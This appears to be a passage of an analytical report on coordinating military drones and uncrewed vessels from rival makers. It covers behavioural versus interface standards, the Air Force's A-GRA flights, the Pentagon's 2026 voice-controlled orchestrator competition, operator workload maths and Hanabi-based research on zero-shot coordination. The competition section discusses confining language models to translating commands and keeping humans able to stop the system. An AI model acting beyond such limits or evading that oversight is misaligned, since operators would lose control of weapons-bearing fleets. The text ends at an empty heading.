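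CSIS concludes that, despite the marketing, no one has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, though it thinks Russia has come closest with the V2U. The same study later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so its distinction between partial and full autonomy is not very firm. Goncharuk (2025) reports in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* that Ukraine's robotic ground vehicles are still mostly under remote control. A vehicle carrying a wounded soldier may stop if it loses its control link, which keeps it out of other vehicles' way but can leave the casualty under fire.

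Software in Ukraine now shares a common picture of the battlefield, records missions, calculates routes for drones in some groups and, in a small fraction of flights, lets the drones set their own order and timing. People still do most of the coordinating. They allocate zones, take turns on frequencies, warn each other about jamming, choose targets and judge whose drone is overhead. Automatic coordination works mainly among drones that run the same software under one operator. When drones from different units meet, coordination usually depends on their crews having planned around each other or being able to talk.

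## Common standards for machines from different makers

The drones in Ukraine that divide work among themselves mostly run one company's software. A force that buys from many makers needs their machines to coordinate with each other, and CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in Ukrainian service. American analysts broadly agree that the Pentagon isn't ready for coordination across companies, but they disagree about what the makers should have in common. The options are common messages, common behaviour, a single program that directs every machine, or as little in common as possible until the machines reach the field.

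### One order, two circles

Suppose two fixed-wing drones from different makers each receive the order "hold at this point". Their points are 1,000 metres apart and the drones are at the same altitude. Neither can hover, so each flies in a circle with a radius of 400 metres.

Drone A's software treats the point as the centre of the circle. If drone B's did the same, the circles would be 200 metres apart at their closest. But B's maker copied crewed aviation, where an aircraft in a holding pattern passes over the point on every lap. B's point is therefore on the edge of its circle, and the centre may be 400 metres nearer to A's. The centres would then be 600 metres apart, less than the 800 required to keep the circles separate, and the drones' paths would cross.

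Both drones received the order correctly, acknowledged it and did what their makers intended. The interface standard worked, but the drones had no common behavioural standard for holding.

The boundary between the two is not sharp. Engineers could resolve this particular dispute by adding fields to the message for the centre, radius and direction of turn. Some interface standards already specify more than formats. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*, a common set of messages for directing missions, also specifies interaction patterns and what programmes must do to comply.

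But extra fields can't cover events that the sender doesn't know about yet, such as a third aircraft flying towards B's circle, B losing contact, or B running low on fuel. B needs rules for these events in advance, and it helps if A's software can predict what B will do.

A few standards cover behaviour of this kind. *AS8024 JAUS Autonomous Capabilities Service Set*, from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines interfaces for five services, including recovering from lost communications and retracing a vehicle's path. Two vehicles that comply could still get in each other's way. If they are driving up a narrow track and only the leader loses contact, it may turn round and meet the one behind it.

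### Common messages or common behaviour

Yamada and Schaefer want the Pentagon to agree on one layer, for tasking and messages, and leave companies free to innovate above and below it. They compare this layer to the internet's transport protocols and USB. Before USB appeared in 1996, people had to open their computers to install the right port for a printer.

The economic case for common standards is strong because a company that builds to one standard can sell to every branch of the armed forces, whereas separate standards split the market. An older standard for connecting weapons to aircraft gives some idea of the savings. Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, say that a compliant weapon takes 1.5 years to integrate instead of 7.5 and saves about $22 million. They work for the Air Force group that promotes the standard, so these figures may overstate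 the savings.

Yamada and Schaefer have a commercial interest in a common layer. Schaefer leads the engineering of Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, which the Air Force has been flying on its combat drones. A common layer would allow Hivemind and its competitors to run on more aircraft.

Their analogies are less encouraging for disputes between machines. A USB printer and a USB camera never have to coordinate with each other, because the computer decides which of them may transmit. Computers on the internet did have to share a network without anyone in charge, and a common message format was not enough. In 1986, computers responded to lost data by resending it over links that were already full, which slowed parts of the early internet almost to a standstill even though every message was in the right format. Engineers solved the problem with a rule about behaviour, which requires a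 computer to send data more slowly when it detects losses.

That rule resembles what CNAS calls a behavioural standard. CNAS wants autonomous systems to have an equivalent of the procedures that operators learn, standardised to the same degree as operators' training and tactics. Its example is a standard for automatically deconflicting movement and fires. The best argument for this approach is that it still works without radio contact. Two drones with the same rule for crossing paths can each follow it without communicating, provided they can detect each other.

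Companies that sell autonomy software compete on how it behaves, so a standard that fixed all of its behaviour would leave them little to compete on. But a standard that covered only who gives way would not have settled the disagreement between the two munitions about a vehicle. An enemy can also exploit a predictable rule, for instance by sending a cheap decoy towards a drone that always gives way, to make it move. CNAS recommends only that the Pentagon explore common standards, and there does not appear to be a public, comprehensive one for military drones yet.

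### One program in charge, or connections made late

CSIS proposes a single orchestration program that accepts any approved machine, so that an Army reconnaissance drone could pass a task to a closer Navy drone. At present, according to CSIS, every drone maker supplies orchestration software for its own drones, and each service is building its own system on top of or beside the Pentagon's Maven Smart System.

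Companies would write this software, but the government would own it. Otherwise, a chief executive's decision or an ally's refusal to deal with a particular vendor could put the whole system at risk. This argument is persuasive for software that an entire force would depend on.

The main technical attraction is that many disputes would never start. For example, a program that assigns both holding points can place them further apart. Engineers would have to specify that B circles differently from A, but they could do so once, in one place, without changing every other machine. But when jamming cuts the drones off from the program, they still need compatible behaviour of their own. The Pentagon held a competition for orchestration software in 2026.

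The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, distrusts standards that the Pentagon fixes early, because the Pentagon can't predict every combination of forces it will need. Hudson would delegate key integration decisions to the field and give people tools that translate between data formats. Engineers used one such tool, STITCHES, to connect the F-35's radar to target recognition software that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had developed separately.

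*Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, Seraphin's related report for Hudson and a defence industry institute, proposes starting with one specific mission and connecting the systems that already exist. Defining requirements and standards from the top down could take decades to produce a single working chain from sensor to weapon. RAND describes the military as designing new interface standards "in the belief" that universal ones will improve interoperability, but that benefit is not guaranteed. Connecting systems after they are built also limits the damage from a bad rule, because the rule doesn't end up in every machine.

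A translator could even correct for the difference between the two circles by sending B a point offset by 400 metres. But somebody has to discover the difference first, and an order can convert cleanly from one format to another without revealing it. The number of translators can also grow quickly. Twenty types of machine would need 190 translators if every pair had its own, compared with 20 if each type translated to and from a common format. Chaining translators together reduces the number but adds places where meaning can get lost.

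These proposals can be combined. A unit can often sort out data formats shortly before a mission, while the engineers can still talk to each other, but nobody can negotiate who gives way once the drones are in the air and out of contact. It therefore seems best to fix a small number of behavioural rules early and leave much of the rest until later.

Getting the services to accept even a few common standards may be the hard part. Seraphin considers organisation and culture a greater obstacle than technology. In May 2026 the Army brought companies together at Fort Carson, Colorado, to make their systems exchange data through open interfaces. CSIS called this a step in the right direction, but only a patch on a fragmented design.

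### The Air Force's combat drones

The Air Force has gone further than most in putting a common standard into practice. It plans to have 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters, ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

The Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) describes how the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) divides the software for these aircraft into two parts. The aircraft's maker provides the flight autonomy, which handles basic flying and safety. A separate company can provide the mission autonomy, which turns a person's broad instructions into actions. An Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* calls the mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". A-GRA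 also fixes the interfaces between the parts.

This lets the Air Force buy the aircraft and the mission software from competing firms, and update the software without reassessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly. The Air Force published the architecture in July 2026 so that any company could build to it, as the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center announced in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

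According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force begins testing mission autonomy package for CCA prototypes*, two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025. Flights with mission software from another company followed in February 2026. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which a person on the ground sent commands to a YFQ-42A running Collins Aerospace's Sidekick.

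On 24 February a YFQ-44A ran a series of tests under Hivemind, switched in the air to Anduril's own Lattice, and repeated the tests before landing. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* reports that since then Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown both companies' aircraft, and a Northrop Grumman test aircraft has also switched between Hivemind and Northrop's software in flight.

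The flights are good evidence for an interface standard. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that testing A-GRA with several partners proves the service is not locked into one vendor, and the flights support his claim.

These flights are much weaker evidence about coordination. On each switching flight, one program at a time controlled one aircraft, so no dispute between machines could arise. When an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air in October 2026, there was again only one drone. None of these accounts describes two drones with rival software settling a dispute. Liu and Noble mention a mission scenario that used the architecture on a large drone and on smaller ones, but General Atomics makes both types.

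In the February flight, Hivemind and Lattice ran the same tests in the same aircraft on the same day. Two programs can both pass a test but fly it differently, so a comparison of their flight paths would be a useful and inexpensive experiment. Engineers could order both programs to hold at a point, then compare the recorded paths to see whether they carry out the order in the same way.

Liu and Noble describe A-GRA as a "platform agnostic messaging standard". Important parts of it were still in development in June 2026. Their objectives for flight tests included handling errors, changing mission plans quickly and managing geographical zones. They were also simplifying the messages that aircraft send directly to each other. FLYING Magazine's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that another company, Merlin Labs, is working on how aircraft detect faults and recover from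 them. A drone needs these functions most when a nearby drone breaks down or the radio fails.

Programmes that adopt UCI have written their own extensions to its messages, so machines that nominally use the same standard may need a translator between them. The next version of UCI will have a core set of messages for directing missions, with more specialised messages in separate profiles.

The Navy has a counterpart called the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture. It divides a vessel's software into services, such as manoeuvring and mission management, and specifies the interfaces between them. COLREGS already govern much of the behaviour at sea that such an architecture does not specify. Both existed before the drone boats collided off California in 2025, but it is not publicly known how closely the boats' software followed either.

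### 190 pairs and 1,140 triples

With *n* types of machine, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of different types that could meet. Twenty types make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing every pair does not ensure that larger groups are safe, as the example of the three boats with contradictory duties showed.

The results also go out of date when a maker changes its software, and testers then have to repeat 19 pair tests and 171 triple tests. If every maker issues four updates a year, testers have to run 1,520 pair tests and 13,680 triple tests annually. Updates also don't reach every machine on the same day. With two versions of each type in use, the number of pairs of different types rises from 190 to 760. The National Academies included version management among the things that make systems interoperable in practice, and here it would greatly reduce the amount of testing.

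A-GRA lets the Air Force update mission software often, which is one of its main benefits but makes this problem worse. Frequent updates are possible because they should not affect whether an aircraft can fly safely. But they may well affect how it behaves towards nearby aircraft, and checking one aircraft's airworthiness won't reveal that.

CNAS proposes that the services link programmes whose machines appear together in the same operational concept, and that testing authorities coordinate their policies and certify that the machines are compatible enough. If the 20 types fell into four separate groups of five, testers would have only 40 pairs and 40 triples to check.

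This is a sensible place to start, but in a war a commander may have to send whatever machines are available, even if they were not planned as a group.

A good behavioural standard could reduce the work much further. If it required any drone holding at a point to stay within 500 metres of it, testers could check each of the 20 types alone instead of testing 1,330 combinations. Drone B would fail, because its circle takes it up to 800 metres from its point. Any drones that passed would stay at least 100 metres apart if their points were at least 1,100 metres apart, however many there were and whoever made them.

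Zaichyk, an AI researcher at the company IDT, recommends a general form of this called compositional verification, in which engineers verify the parts and derive the behaviour of the whole from them. She would combine it with a shared understanding of mission terms. Seraphin also favours testing systems individually, because waiting to assemble the complete set is slow. But individual tests are enough only when a rule like the 500-metre limit connects them to the behaviour of the group. Such rules are fairly easy to write for disputes over space, but much harder for disputes over facts.

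### What a shared simulation can and can't find

For combinations that no simple rule covers, CNAS recommends common simulation tools alongside live tests. Each maker could supply a copy of its software, and testers could run a thousand encounters for every pair or triple. At one minute per encounter, 100 computers would finish all 190 pairs in about 32 hours and all 1,140 triples in about eight days, far faster than any test range could.

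Makers that used the same simulation during development could also catch problems early. B's maker would probably find the crossing circles long before the drone flew.

The Air Force has a shared test tool for A-GRA, which it updates when the architecture changes. Tests of this kind do find differences between suppliers working from the same specification. Liu and Noble report results for five companies that were each building software for a communications system called DLOS. Two had passed 13 of the 14 conformance tests, and the others had passed 9, 10 and 14, though the perfect score was still the supplier's own claim. All five were still developing their software, so the failures are not surprising.

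A simulation contains only the problems somebody thought to include. If it gives every machine the same perfect clock, for instance, it will never reproduce the timing errors that can make one aircraft appear as two tracks. Each maker also knows the most about how its own product fails, but has little commercial reason to put all of that into a model its competitors will use.

Large numbers of successful runs can also be misleading. Even if a simulation is perfectly realistic, machines that complete 1,000 encounters in it without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. In a force whose machines met 1,000 times a day, that would mean about three failures a day.

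Live tests should therefore look for errors in the simulation. Testers could use the simulation to find the worst combinations, then fly some of those and a few that looked safe. If a supposedly safe combination gets into difficulty, the simulation needs correcting before anyone relies on its other results.

### Allies with different rules

Western countries usually expect to fight in coalitions, and CNAS (2025) warns that AI and autonomy make it harder for their forces to work together. Yamada and Schaefer point out that allies bring their own technical standards. Even if allies resolve these differences and their drones exchange every message perfectly, the drones may still have different permission to act.

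For example, country A lets its drones attack certain targets within a defined area without further approval. Country B requires a person to approve each attack. A drone from A reaches the edge of its area and hands a target over to a drone from B, which accepts. Jamming then prevents B's operator from giving approval, so B's drone circles and waits. A's drone has already removed the target from its list, so neither drone attacks it.

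The machines could avoid this if each one declared in advance what it may do alone, what needs approval, and whether it can currently reach the person who gives that approval. A's drone would then keep the task or refer it to a commander. The message format could easily include this information, but governments may be reluctant to provide it, because an enemy that learned which drones had to wait for approval would know which links to jam. A drone's permissions may also change during a mission if its government tightens the rules.

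Passing information from B to A raises a harder problem. If B's drone finds the vehicle and A's drone attacks it without human approval, B's government has helped with an attack that its own rules would have forbidden. B's government could mark its data for use only in attacks that a person approves, but the mark would work only if A's government had agreed to respect it and A's software obeyed it.

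Governments have to settle this between themselves before they deploy the machines. If they can't agree, it is probably safest to give each country's drones a separate area and send a person any request to cross the boundary or use the other country's data.

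## One operator in charge of many vehicles: the Pentagon's 2026 competition

Allies with incompatible rules may have to refer disputes to a person, but this works only if the person has time to settle them. In 2026 the Pentagon held a competition for orchestration software that would let one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles of different makes in the air, on land and at sea. Pentagon officials say the operator supplies the judgement that the vehicles lack. Michael Dodd, then acting deputy director of DIU, the office that paused the L3Harris contract after the drone boat collision, said the vehicles were "nothing without the intelligence and experience of the operator".

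### The competition so far

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced the competition on 13 January, with up to $100 million in awards. DIU ran it with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The competition consists of sprints of increasing difficulty. A company that fails one is eliminated, and nobody can join after the start.

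Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being told they were accepted, and that the stages were to take six months.

The competition was still running ten months later. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon promised on 19 November to publish the results once the competition ends. According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with a range of vehicles.

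The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many vehicles one operator directed in these tests. That number would mean little without data on how often the vehicles needed the operator's help, how long the operator took to give it, and what the vehicles did when the operator was busy or out of contact.

Most public information about the entrants comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are competing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google had also applied successfully but withdrew on 11 February, after an internal ethics review.

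### From a sentence to a set of tasks

Suppose an operator has four aerial drones and two boats at night, and only drone 3 has a thermal camera. The operator says, "Watch the harbour entrance and the north beach until dawn." Orchestration software might handle this in six steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A language model turns the text into a structured order that states the tasks, places, times and limits.
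3. Planning software checks the order against fixed limits, such as closed airspace, and breaks it into smaller tasks.
4. The software assigns each task to a vehicle.
5. It converts each assignment into commands that the particular vehicle accepts.
6. It follows the vehicles' reports and changes the assignments when something goes wrong.

Real products divide the work differently. Scout AI, a company not known to be in the competition, sells an orchestrator called Fury. According to the trade publication NextGen Defense, Fury verifies the mission plan before assigning roles, then monitors progress and adjusts the tasks. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* adds that Fury enforces limits on timing, priorities and authority across the fleet. These are the company's own claims.

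Fury gives each vehicle its task in natural language, so software has to interpret language twice, once for the fleet and again for each vehicle. Two vehicles could then interpret the same phrase differently, as the two drones did when both were ordered to hold at a point.

An ambiguous order can cause a dispute before any vehicle moves. One of the Pentagon's sample commands is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (a USV is an uncrewed boat). If two groups of boats start 2 kilometres apart and each moves 5 kilometres east of its own position, they will stay 2 kilometres apart. But if the software interprets the order as a place 5 kilometres east of the operator, both groups will head for the same place. A human crew would probably guess the right meaning, because they would know why the operator wanted the boats moved.

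In another sample order, vehicles must hold position, save their batteries and wait for further instructions unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. A hovering drone can't hold position and save its battery for long, because hovering drains it. It could save power by landing, but would then lose its view of the line. The order also specifies when to stop waiting, but not what to do next. If only one drone sees the threat cross, the others will keep waiting unless it can alert them.

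In the harbour example, both places need the thermal camera, so the order gives drone 3 two tasks. The software could send it back and forth, or use an ordinary camera at one place. The same problem arises if the operator gives separate orders, asking for the entrance at one o'clock and the beach at half past. If the latest order takes priority, the software would leave the entrance unwatched, possibly without the operator intending it. Giving priority to the earliest order could make the software ignore something urgent.

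A vehicle may also reject its task. The Air Force's combat drones use separate software for basic flying and safety, and a drone built this way might reject an assignment because its battery is too low to get home. This is the easiest failure to handle if the drone reports the reason, because the software that assigns tasks can choose another vehicle or change the task.

Silence is harder to interpret. If drone 3 stops reporting on its way to the beach, it may have crashed, or it may be carrying on without a radio link. If the software sends drone 4 to replace it, both may arrive at the same place. The operator's screen can add to the confusion by showing drone 3 at its last reported position. At 15 metres per second, a drone that has been silent for 90 seconds could be up to 1,350 metres from that position.

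DIU evidently had this in mind when it wrote its guidance to companies, which requires realistic information about communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control" (quoted in Breaking Defense). A screen that met this requirement might show a growing circle around drone 3's last position and state its fallback behaviour. It should also distinguish orders the operator has sent from orders the drone has confirmed.

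### Translating orders or controlling drones

Language models make this kind of software much more practical. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG at the launch, wanted people to command vehicles in plain language, by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus. People disagree about how much the model should do beyond translating these commands.

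The most detailed public account is of a bid by a team led by Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, that included OpenAI's technology. Two people told Bloomberg the technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said its partners had chosen to use its open-source model.

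The bid assigned the software that controls the drones to another company, Noda AI. But a graphic in the same document showed OpenAI's software inside a box labelled "Orchestrator" and described its function as command-and-control. The published description doesn't make the division of work clear.

Other bids gave AI companies larger roles. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI are collaborating on the entire project. Anthropic also applied, unsuccessfully. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* cites one person who told Bloomberg that Anthropic's model, Claude, would have translated a commander's intent and coordinated the fleet, but made no targeting or weapons decisions. Humans would have been able to monitor the system and stop it, though a stop command would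 have needed a working link to the vehicles.

Some defence officials are alarmed by the idea of connecting chatbots to weapons. Several of Bloomberg's sources said it was important to limit generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling how drones behave. Such models sometimes produce false output that looks reliable. The risk grows as the competition moves from software alone to real vehicles and, in its last stages, to sharing target information and directing vehicles from "launch to termination".

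Limiting the model to translation is sensible, but the model still affects decisions. Two groups of boats may end up in the same water, depending on how the model interprets "5 kilometers east". Conventional software can check that the translated order names real vehicles and permitted places. This catches an order to a drone that doesn't exist, but if the fleet has both a drone 3 and a drone 13, it doesn't catch an order to drone 13 when the operator said drone 3.

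The software can catch more of these errors by reading each order back and waiting for the operator to confirm it, much as pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers. The readback should give the software's interpretation of the order rather than repeat the operator's words: "Group 1 and group 2 each move 5 kilometres east from their current positions." The operator can then notice a wrong interpretation before the boats move. But listening takes several seconds, which the operator may not have.

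### Eighty seconds of work in every minute

Suppose each vehicle raises one dispute every ten minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to understand and settle it. Each vehicle then creates an average of two seconds of work per minute, so one operator can handle at most 30 vehicles. Forty vehicles would create 80 seconds of work every minute.

An operator would run into trouble well before that, because disputes don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and one person handles them in turn, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a dispute as

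ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

where s is the 20 seconds that each dispute takes and ρ is the fraction of the operator's time that disputes fill.

| Vehicles | Work per minute | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 25 | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 29 | 58 seconds | 4 minutes 50 seconds |
| 40 | 80 seconds | Grows for as long as the mission lasts |

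Even an operator supervising only ten vehicles can't settle some disputes in time. Two small drones flying head-on may meet within five seconds, so they have to avoid each other on their own even if the operator has no other vehicles to supervise. A person can still help divide tasks or resolve conflicting orders, where a delay of a minute may do little harm.

The averages also assume that the disputes are independent, but jamming, a sudden storm or a badly worded order can affect the whole fleet at once. If all ten vehicles raise a dispute at the same moment, the last one waits three minutes for an answer, even though the operator is idle two-thirds of the time on an ordinary day.

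Twenty seconds may also be optimistic. The coordinator who suspects that two radar tracks are one aircraft needs about half a minute to find out by radio. At 30 seconds per dispute, the limit falls from 30 vehicles to 20. Reading orders back also lowers the limit. If it adds five seconds to each dispute, the workload of an operator with 25 vehicles rises from 50 seconds per minute to 62.5.

Software could shorten the work by recommending an answer to each dispute. If the operator needed only five seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, 40 vehicles would again require 20 seconds of work per minute. But the operator may come to trust the recommendations too readily, as Patriot crews did with their computers, and then contribute little judgement.

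### A hundred robots and one commander

Field trials suggest that one person can nonetheless direct far more than 30 vehicles in some conditions. DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. It ended with a field experiment at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021.

Researchers from Oregon State University fitted a swarm commander with wearable sensors to estimate workload during missions with more than 100 robots. The estimate often passed the level that the researchers counted as overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

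This is consistent with the arithmetic because the commander mostly gave a tactic to a group of robots, and the software worked out what each robot should do. With 100 vehicles and 20 seconds per dispute, one person can keep up only if each vehicle needs help less than once every 33 minutes. The number of vehicles therefore matters less than how often they need help, which depends on how much the software can settle without the operator.

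The trial is limited evidence about fleets that combine machines from rival makers. Its robots were of several kinds, but they worked under one team's system, so there were fewer ways for communication between them to go wrong. A few minutes of overload may also be harmless in an exercise but disastrous in a battle, where an enemy would try to cause several problems at once.

A more recent Pentagon demonstration provides less evidence about supervision. In an experiment on 8 January 2026, four drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. With so few drones and the targets already chosen, the operator may have had no disputes to settle.

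### Making the vehicles wait

Designers can protect an overloaded operator by having each vehicle stop when it raises a dispute and wait for an answer. This keeps the decision with a person and limits the harm during the wait, provided that stopping is safe. A ground vehicle can often park, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle, which uses fuel and airspace.

An operator who settles three disputes a minute can keep up with 30 working vehicles, so in a fleet of 40 about ten would be waiting for a decision at any moment. Buying 40 more would not get any more work done, because the number waiting would also rise by 40.

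When the links fail, the operator cannot answer any disputes. If each of the 40 vehicles raises disputes at random, once every ten minutes on average, about 25 of them will have stopped after ten minutes without contact. After the link returns, the operator needs more than eight minutes to deal with those 25, while the rest of the fleet keeps raising new disputes. An enemy who knew that the vehicles stop and wait for an answer could also paralyse the fleet by jamming it for long enough. Each vehicle therefore needs a time limit, after which it switches to a fallback behaviour that needs no answer.

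### Letting software settle the minor disputes

The competition leans towards having software settle disputes. Breaking Defense describes the challenge as building an orchestrator that can adapt its plan to new information without freezing and asking for instructions. If 40 vehicles produced four disputes a minute and software settled three of them, the operator would have only one a minute to settle.

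The time saved would probably be smaller, because software would settle the easy disputes. Suppose three easy disputes take the operator ten seconds each and a hard one takes 50, for the same total of 80 seconds. Software that handles the three easy ones removes 75 per cent of the disputes but only 37.5 per cent of the operator's work, leaving 50 seconds of hard decisions in every minute.

Somebody also has to define which disputes are minor. A dispute over which of two survey drones photographs a bridge usually is, but one over whether a vehicle is friendly is not, even if the software rates its answer as near certain. The software settles minor disputes without telling anyone, so its mistakes may go unnoticed. At three disputes a minute, an error rate of 1 per cent means almost two wrong decisions an hour, which is tolerable if the result is a duplicated photograph.

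The effect of a failed link depends on where the orchestrator software runs. If it runs only at the operator's station, a jammed vehicle loses contact with both the software and the operator. DIU's guidance states that the orchestrator may eventually have to run in the field, disconnected from the cloud.

Putting a copy of the software on several vehicles keeps it within the fleet's reach, but the copies can then make conflicting decisions. If jamming splits the fleet in two, the copy in each half may detect that no vehicle in its half is watching the harbour entrance and send a drone there. Both copies are working correctly with the information they have. Engineers can reduce the risk by assigning each copy a separate area in advance, although some places may then go unwatched.

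### Setting priorities before the mission

The operator can also make some decisions in advance. If the operator ranks the harbour entrance above the north beach, the software can send drone 3 to the entrance without further input. A ranked list of ten tasks settles all 45 possible conflicts between two of them. Even at 20 seconds per entry, the operator can write the list in less than three and a half minutes, and can do so when there is time to think and consult other people.

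A strict ranking of tasks may pull a drone away from a nearly finished survey to begin a slightly more important one that could have waited two minutes. It also can't settle which of two boats with equally important tasks goes through a channel first, or whether a vehicle is friendly.

Priorities are the most reliable method when links fail, because each vehicle can carry the list with it, but the list can go out of date. If a boat capsizes off the north beach while the fleet is out of contact, a human pilot would go and look, but drone 3 will keep watching the entrance, even if its camera picks up people in the water, unless somebody has ranked rescue above both tasks.

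Changing the list during the mission brings back the problem of lost messages, because some vehicles may keep using the old one. The software could number each version and switch to a new one only once every vehicle had confirmed it, but then a single jammed drone could hold up the change for the whole fleet. Scheduling the change for a later time gives messages longer to arrive, though some vehicles may still not receive them. It is probably safest to make only changes that do little harm if some vehicles miss them, such as adding a task for a drone that has none.

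## Software that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners

A ranked list of priorities covers only the situations its designers anticipated. Machine-learning researchers have tried to give software something closer to a ship's officer's judgement by letting it learn how to work with others instead of giving it every rule. To be useful among machines from rival makers, such software has to work with partners it did not train with.

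### Private conventions

Developers often train cooperating programs by having them work with copies of themselves over a huge number of attempts, a method called self-play. Each program adjusts its behaviour to raise the team's score. This produces teams that work very well together, but their members can learn to rely on signals that outside partners can't interpret.

The standard test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners is the card game Hanabi, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Hanabi Challenge* because it depends on reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions. Two to five players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and can score at most 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players share information mainly through hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's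 hand. Hints are limited and three mistakes end the game, so a player has to work out why a partner gave a particular hint at that moment.

Programs that train together can adopt conventions that other programs may not share. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play its leftmost card, whatever its colour. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found that one program used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained program took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Both programs used the same message format, so checking them against an interface standard would not have revealed the problem.

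Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs with the leading method of the time, varying the random starting point and the design of the neural network. The programs averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with each other.

### How other-play works

Suppose two programs that were trained separately must each pick one of ten levers without communicating. If both pick the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Programs that train together will settle on one of the nine because it scores higher. But programs trained separately may have settled on different ones, so their average score together is only about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that both can single out without prior agreement, and they score 0.9 if they choose it.

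Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, steers programs towards choices like the tenth lever:

1. Engineers list the task's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, they can swap the colours.
2. At the start of each training game, the computer gives each player its own random relabelling, so one player's blue may be the other's red.
3. The programs play, and training reinforces whatever scored well.
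4. Over many games, a convention that depends on a particular colour stops paying, because the partner sees a different colour each time.

Self-play chooses strategies π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> to maximise the expected score J(π<sub>1</sub>, π<sub>2</sub>). Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>)) over all relabellings φ.

Other-play raised the average score between programs that had not trained together from 2.52 to 15.32. The score rose to 22.07 when the programs also practised predicting which cards were playable. That practice without other-play gave 17.65, so other-play was not responsible for all of the improvement. Other-play also allowed one program to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", because swapping the colours does not disrupt that convention.

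People also found other-play programs easier to play with. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play program, though they still lost all three lives in 45 per cent of the other-play games. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which the best program averaged 16.5 points with 21 people it had not trained with.

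### When an arbitrary convention is the best answer

Avoiding arbitrary conventions has a cost. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give an abstract game whose scores fit two boats meeting head-on:

| | Other boat turns to starboard | Other boat turns to port | Other boat slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turn to starboard** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
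| **Turn to port** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Slow down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under self-play, one maker's boats may learn to turn to starboard and another's to port. If makers are evenly split between the two habits, pairs of boats from randomly chosen makers score zero on average. Other-play teaches every boat to slow down, which scores 1. COLREGS requires both boats to turn to starboard, which scores 2. A published rule therefore does better than learned caution when one exists and every boat follows it. Learned cooperation is more useful in situations that the rule's writers did not foresee.

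### Results in 2025 and 2026

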